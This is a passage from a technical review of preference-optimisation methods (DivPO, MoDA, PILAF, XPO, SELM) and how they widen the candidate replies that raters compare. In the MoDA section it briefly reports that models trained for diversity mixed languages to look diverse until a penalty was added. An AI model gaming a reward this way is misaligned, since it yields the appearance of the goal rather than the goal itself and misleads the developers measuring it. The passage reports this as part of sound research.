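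The researchers would also need to compare two training methods. In the first, they would finish every run by restarting from the original policy and training on all six rounds of comparisons in random order. In the frozen condition, the two collection orders would then provide the same candidate sets with the same judges, so the results could differ only by chance. In the regenerated condition, the pooled data could differ systematically only because earlier choices had changed the candidates. In the second method, the researchers would continue training from the latest weights, which would show the combined effect of training order and changing candidates. Some developers would face this combined effect in practice.

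The table shows how to interpret results from the version that continues from the latest weights. A "gap" there is a difference between the two orders that is too large to plausibly come from random seeds alone.

| Frozen candidates | Regenerated candidates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | No gap | Any order effect is too small for this number of runs to detect |
| Gap | Similar gap | The order of training, for example because later rounds overwrite earlier ones |
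| No gap | Gap | Early choices changed the candidates that the later judge saw |
| Gap | Larger or smaller gap | Training order matters, and changing candidates add to its effect or offset it |

The direction of a gap can also suggest its cause. If each judge has more influence when it goes last, later training is probably overwriting earlier training. If each has more influence when it goes first, its choices may have removed the alternatives that the other judge would have picked. The researchers could then add several rounds in which each judge supplies half the choices. If the gap fades, that would fit the uniqueness result for a reference policy that doesn't fully follow the current policy. If it persists, some replies may have become too rare to sample, or training may have generalised between replies in a way that later choices don't reverse.

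### How much random variation to expect

A single run can be misleading. Roe and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained that model.

These figures probably overstate the noise in an ordinary experiment. Roe and colleagues replicated runs they had selected because the trait grew, and some were close to a threshold. For hopelessness, which accounted for 36 of the 43 successful replications, two extra seed examples could turn a barely noticeable trait into a strong one. Amplification under continued DPO was much less sensitive to small changes in the training settings. Ferbach and colleagues also found little variation among three runs of their image experiment.

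Still, the contrast between 43 and 1 shows why an order experiment should repeat each run from the first round. If researchers branched all their runs from one first-round model, they would hide the variation from that round and might mistake it for an effect of order.

Three runs in each order would be too few. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of them every run in one order scores above every run in the other, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time. Eight runs in each order, the number of seeds in most of Wolf and colleagues' configurations, would reliably detect only a gap of about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation would take about 17 runs in each order, assuming a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Testing whether regenerating the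 candidates changes the gap by one standard deviation would take about 32 runs in each of the four combinations of order and candidates.

Using human raters for the regenerated condition would be expensive, because every run produces new candidates that need new ratings. With 17 runs in each of the two orders, six rounds per run and 500 choices per round, the experiment would require 102,000 choices, nearly half as many as the whole Community Alignment dataset contains. Model judges are a cheaper first step, and their instructions stay fixed.

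A later version with people should include some of the same comparisons at the start and end of the study, to check whether participants' preferences have shifted towards the kind of advice they have been reading.

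## Ways to widen the candidates and keep rare options available

A developer who wants raters to see the question about the sister's hopes can change how the model writes candidates, how training treats rare replies, which pairs raters compare, or what carries over from one round to the next. Some of these changes make rare replies more common, while others only get more information from the replies the policy already writes, which doesn't help with a reply it almost never writes.

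### Changing how candidates are written

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, changes only the prompt. The developer asks the model to write several replies and state a probability for each, then draws candidates from that list. The idea is that a collapsed model gives a single typical answer when asked for one reply, but could still supply different candidates when asked for a distribution, because the typical answer to that request is a varied list. The best evidence for writing candidates together is the fixed-judge experiment, where negatively correlated sampling quadrupled coverage of traditional values, although its prompt didn't ask for probabilities.

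Prompting for variety doesn't always work. *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and use it to randomize its answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a training method discussed below, tested this prompt on the open model Qwen3-8B. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" with each method, the model named 18 different shades by ordinary sampling and 16 with the random string.

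Drawing candidates from several models helps only if some of them write the rare kind of reply more often. PRISM's replies came from 21 models, yet the student models trained on PRISM learned little about tradition. A developer should therefore measure how often each model writes the rare kind of reply before paying for a larger pool.

Human-written options can widen the candidates further, because a person can write a reply that no available model would. Suppose the policy asks about the sister's hopes in one reply out of 10,000, and 70% of raters would prefer that reply to the usual one. With η at 0.1, the optimal policy would give it about a third of the probability. But if raters see four sampled candidates for each of 5,000 prompts, only about two of the 5,000 sets will include it. If a writer adds a reply with that question to every set, raters can compare it with the usual reply thousands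 of times. Llama 3's annotators did something similar when they edited the replies they had chosen.

Writing a reply takes longer than picking one, though, and a human reply may stand out for its length or tone. Raters could then choose it for its style, and the policy would learn the style instead of the advice. The exact text is also far from anything the policy would generate, so training on it helps only if the network generalises to similar replies that it can produce.

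### Training a more varied policy

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave DPO's loss alone and change which pairs enter it. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in four steps:

1. Sample a pool of replies from the policy.
2. Score every reply with a reward model.
3. Put the replies near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how wide the groups are. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the groups are replies scoring at least 7 and replies scoring at most 3.
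4. Take the most unusual reply in the top group as chosen and the most common one in the bottom group as rejected.

With ρ at zero, this is ordinary best-against-worst DPO. With a larger ρ, a rarer response can be chosen even if it scores slightly lower. The developer decides what "unusual" means. Lanchantin and colleagues tried defining it by low probability under the model, by rare words, and by another language model's judgement.

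DivPO addresses training's tendency to preserve or magnify the reference policy's preferences among equally good replies. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, giving each a first name, birthplace and job. Before this training, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and an average of 24% of its values for the three attributes were unique. Online DPO, which generates new pairs at every training step, reduced that average to 9%, while online DivPO raised it to 54%. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% more diverse attributes is the difference between the two methods in percentage points. Online DivPO's share of unique values was more than six times online DPO's.

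In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more different words than DPO, and its reward-model score was 6.4% lower. When another model turned the lists into full stories, the gain in unique words shrank to 15%.

If two kinds of reply are equally good but the rarer one is always labelled as chosen, the data look as if every rater preferred it, and enough DPO training on fixed pairs could make it the dominant reply. Online DivPO can correct for this because it keeps updating which reply counts as rare. This may partly explain why online DivPO reached 54% on the invented people, while the version with fixed pairs reached 45%.

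The method also needs a score for every reply in the pool. The story test used 100 replies per prompt, which is too many for raters to read, so in practice a reward model sets the quality threshold. If that model learned from similar candidates, its scores for unusual replies are extrapolations. The pool can also miss rare kinds of reply. A kind that makes up 2% of samples appears in 87% of pools of 100, but one that makes up one in a million appears in only 0.01%.

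*Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to give different replies under different numbered roles. The method, called MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the instructions and has each of six roles answer the same prompt. Each reply earns

reward = w_q · quality + w_d · gate · distance + penalties

where w_q and w_d are weights. The distance is how far the reply lies from the nearest of the other five in embedding space. The gate is 1 if the reply's reward-model score reaches a threshold based on five replies from the starting model, and 0 otherwise, so a strange but poor reply earns nothing for being different. The penalties discourage excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role. Without the language penalty, models sometimes mixed languages to look diverse.

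When a prompt has no role, the model gives its ordinary single answer. A developer could therefore use the roles to widen the candidate sets for preference data without making the deployed model's answers less predictable.

On held-out open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's replies rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The distance measure resembles the quantity that training rewarded, so it probably overstates the gain in diversity. The score from a separate classifier, which judges whether two replies differ in meaning, rose only from 0.40 to 0.47. On a task that asked for plausible future research papers, diversity barely changed and quality fell slightly.

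The balance between variety and quality was worse when the model reasoned before answering. On NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's answers are, embedding distance tripled but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The paper's example shows how much apparent diversity depends on how it is measured. Asked six times for a well-received book, the original model always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Replies about the café could likewise discuss rent, suppliers and family loans, and lie far apart in embedding space, yet all advise frankness.

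### Choosing more informative pairs

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between two goals. Fitting the recorded choices makes a model better at predicting what raters will choose, but the developer wants the policy to write replies that raters would score highly. When pairs are sampled directly from the policy, a training step that improves the predictions may not be the one that most improves the replies.

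Half of PILAF's pairs come straight from the policy. For the other half, PILAF draws one reply from each of two altered versions of it:

π⁺(token) ∝ π(token) · [π(token)/π₀(token)]^η

π⁻(token) ∝ π(token) · [π₀(token)/π(token)]^η

π⁺ exaggerates the changes that training has made since the reference policy, and π⁻ partly undoes them. Raters therefore compare a reply from further along the current direction with one from further back. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Feng and colleagues prove that the exact version of this scheme makes the two goals' gradients point the same way, apart from a second-order error. The practical version approximates it token by token.

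Their analysis also explains which comparisons are informative. If raters prefer one reply with probability h, the comparison's weight is proportional to h(1 − h), which is largest when the replies are similar in quality. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that pairs with close scores worked best. To be informative, the replies must also differ in ways that affect the model's parameters.

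To test the method, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with a reward model as the rater. In the large-batch setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training and labelling. It ended with a reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25, compared with −10.16 and 35 for ordinary sampling. When both methods started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset, PILAF again finished with a higher reward and a lower divergence. Generating a pair takes an average of three forward passes per token instead of two. All the batch runs started from the same first-round policy, so the comparison leaves out variation from the first round.

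PILAF saves rater time, but it hardly helps with rare options. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's replies include a question about the sister's hopes, and training has cut this to 2%. With η at 0.1, π⁻ raises the share only to 2.6%, and π⁺ lowers it to 1.6%. Across all of PILAF's pairs, 4.0% have the question in exactly one reply, compared with 3.9% under ordinary sampling.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study a similar design. They mix pairs drawn evenly from all possible replies with pairs in which one side favours replies that training has made more likely and the other favours replies it has made less likely. In a simplified setting with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each reply, drawing pairs evenly keeps the error below 0.588^T after T steps, which guarantees an error below one in a million after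 27 steps. The mixed sampler converges quadratically. Each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.1 could fall below one in a million in about three steps. The mixed sampler loses this quadratic rate when the gradients are noisy.

Sampling uniformly from all possible texts would produce gibberish, so the practical version draws on the policies' own distributions. Shi and colleagues report improvements of 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another over standard DPO. Their theory covers how fast DPO reaches its target when every reply has some chance of being compared, a condition that a collapsed policy does not meet in practice.

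### Why a good but improbable reply may never be tested

Ordinary on-policy sampling relies on chance to find new replies. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail.

Suppose there are only two possible replies to the café question, and the reference policy gives the one about the sister's hopes once in a million replies. Raters prefer this rare reply to the usual one 73% of the time, a lead of 1 point. With η at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the rare reply's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and so would give it more than 99% of the time. But 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have a 2% chance of including it.

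Nearly every pair contains the usual reply twice. DPO gives each copy a 50% chance of being preferred under any policy, so these pairs leave the policy unchanged. The next round starts with the same one-in-a-million chance of producing the rare reply, and adding rounds helps only as much as adding pairs would.

Xie and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever η is below about 0.087. For each such η, there is a reference policy for which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying at least an eighth of a point below the best objective value throughout its first

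½ · e^(1/(8η))

rounds, with one pair per round. That is about 134,000 rounds for an η of 0.01 and 36 billion for 0.005. A weak KL penalty makes the problem worse because it allows the optimum to lie further from the reference policy, while the first candidates still come from the reference policy itself. The theorem doesn't cover the η of 0.1 in Dong and colleagues' pipeline.

### Adding an exploration bonus

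XPO, the algorithm in the same paper, adds one term to DPO's loss:

b · Σ log π(ã_i) − Σ log σ( η log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − η log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Each ã_i is a reply that the reference policy generated in an earlier round, and b sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the first sum lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual replies. Since probabilities sum to one, other replies become more likely.

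In the example with two replies, the first round almost certainly produces two copies of the usual reply. The DPO part of the loss then has no gradient, so only the bonus changes the policy, shifting probability to the untested question. XPO draws one candidate from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so the next pair is likely to contain the question and the usual reply, and a rater can choose between them. If raters dislike the question, their choices add to the DPO part until it outweighs the bonus.

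Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts as if untested options might be good. Testing an option either confirms that it is good or removes the uncertainty about it.

Leaving out factors for the range of scores, XPO needs about

C · log|Π| / ε²

comparisons to come within ε of the best objective value. Here |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. C compares those policies with the best possible source of candidates, not with the reference policy. With two replies, a source that wrote each half the time would make C equal to 2. Measured against the reference policy in the example, the corresponding constant could be a million. The developer doesn't need to know the ideal source, which appears only in the proof.

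The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a policy class that contains the optimum, and training that finds the global minimum of a loss that may have many local minima. Real models can write far more than two replies. The bonus lowers the probability of familiar replies without specifying what should replace them, so it may produce unusual opening sentences before unusual advice.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind verbalized sampling, independently derived a similar term in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Several reward models may fit the same comparisons equally well, and their method, SELM, favours the one that gives its best reply the highest score. The resulting policy then generates that reply. In each round, the latest policy writes one new reply, a ranking model compares it with two replies from a fixed dataset, and the best and worst of the three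 form a pair. SELM then replaces the reference policy with the newly trained one, while XPO's experiments kept the original reference throughout. SELM's guarantee applies to a theoretical version that is closer to XPO.

The table compares three rounds of each method with three rounds of DPO without a bonus. The figures are percentage win rates on two benchmarks where a language model judges chat replies. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

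| Method and starting model | Benchmark | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| XPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| SELM, Zephyr 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.19 | 24.25 |
| SELM, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

The gains are small. Xie and colleagues warn that training with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's advantage in either row. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports gains of 16 and 12 points over the two starting models, but DPO without the bonus produces most of both gains. A very small bonus made almost no difference, and a large one was less effective.

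Feng and colleagues tested XPO independently, using its loss and its way of drawing candidates together as one of their baselines. In the large-batch setting, this baseline beat ordinary sampling on the full objective, scoring −12.80 against −13.68. With new labels at every training step, it did worst of the four methods, scoring −8.96 against −7.11 for ordinary sampling.

An exploration bonus helps a developer find better replies, but it doesn't necessarily keep several good ones available. Neither paper on these bonuses measures how many kinds of reply the policy still produces after training. In SELM's tests, a stronger bonus concentrated the policy's replies in a region that the ranking model scored highly. Training with a bonus may therefore sample a view that most raters dislike, then remove it again after it loses the comparison.

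### Keeping options alive between rounds

A developer can also reserve part of every candidate set for replies from a fixed source, which sets a minimum for how often rare replies appear. If two of every four candidates come from the original reference policy, and 2% of that policy's replies include a question about the sister's hopes, at least about 4% of sets will include the question, even if the current policy never produces it. The minimum depends on how often the source produces the question, and would be 36% if the source's rate were 20%.

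In the repeated-update model, more off-policy candidates also make cycles less likely, but raters then spend time on weaker text. If the current policy's reply beats the old one 95% of the time (h = 0.95), h(1 − h) is about a fifth of its value for an even match.

Keeping the reference policy fixed stops a slim majority's preference from compounding over the rounds, but it doesn't put rare replies in front of raters. The penalty for moving away from the reference also limits how far the policy can move in total. A developer who wants large improvements over many rounds will have to weaken the penalty, which brings back some of the concentration that the fixed reference was meant to prevent.

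Restarting each round from the initial model restores its ability to write replies that earlier training suppressed. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, this allowed runs to recover from an early mistake. However, the developer has to repeat the whole training run every round, and restarting doesn't provide evidence about replies that nobody has compared.

Refitting on all accumulated choices, as XPO does, keeps the evidence about replies that have since become rare. Suppose each of six rounds collects 10,000 pairs, and the question makes up 2% of replies in the first round but 0.1% afterwards. The first round yields about 392 pairs that compare the question with something else, and each later round yields about 20. If raters are evenly split, a fit to the last round alone estimates the share who prefer the question with a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points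 for a fit to all six rounds.

Reusing old comparisons has its own risks. The old judgments still influence training after raters change their minds, and most of the old pairs compare replies that the policy no longer writes. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the mix of candidates in the pooled data also affects the result.

### What wider sets ask of raters and designers

The simplest way to widen the options is to show raters more replies per prompt, but this takes more reading time. If each reply has 200 words and a rater reads 240 words a minute, a pair takes less than two minutes and a set of eight takes almost seven. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore cover about a quarter as many prompts with sets of eight as with pairs. Two deliberately different replies may teach more than eight similar ones, so methods that change how candidates are written look attractive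 for human data.

Those methods require someone to decide which differences count. DivPO needs a measure of rarity, and MoDA needs a measure of distance. When a model is prompted for "diverse values", the choice depends on how the model interprets "values". A designer who thinks to vary candidates by frankness may never think to vary them by religion, and raters can't correct that omission if they don't see it.

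Contrasts can also obscure one another. Suppose one reply about the café is frank, short and secular, and the other is gentle, long and religious. The pair covers both ends of three dimensions, but if raters prefer the second reply, the developer can't tell whether they liked its gentleness, its length or its religious advice. Four replies can separate the three if each pair of features occurs in every combination:

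| Reply | Tone | Length | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frank | Short | Secular |
| B | Frank | Long | Religious |
| C | Gentle | Short | Religious |
| D | Gentle | Long | Secular |

Even this assumes that each feature affects raters the same way regardless of the other features. Replies made to fit such a plan may also sound artificial, so a rater may reject a religious reply because it is stilted, not because it is religious.

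The published tests do not cover most of these problems with human raters. The table shows who or what supplied the judgements behind each method's main results.

| Method | Source of judgements | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated sampling | GPT-4o | Coverage of four broad values and how well models learned them |
| DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Reward model and format checks | Variety of words, names, cities and jobs |
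| MoDA (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | Reward models and benchmarks | Distance in meaning and answer quality |
| PILAF (Feng and colleagues) | Reward model | Reward and KL divergence |
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Preference model | Chat and academic benchmarks |
| SELM (*Self-Exploring Language Models*) | Ranking model | Chat and academic benchmarks |

People have chosen between jointly written replies on a large scale for Community Alignment, so the method is at least practical with human raters. Anthropic and Meta have also collected human choices between replies from different models. Neither practice is a controlled test of whether a wider range of candidates helps a model learn what people value.

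Only negatively correlated sampling has results on values themselves. DivPO's most visible success was in vocabulary. "Witness" appeared in 11 of DPO's 16 word lists for a story called "The Eyes of the World", and DivPO replaced it with a wider range of words, including "omniscient", "maelstrom" and "perspicacious". To check whether a method like this also widens the range of advice, a developer could label the candidates for the café question by what they recommend, then count how many sets offer raters a real choice.
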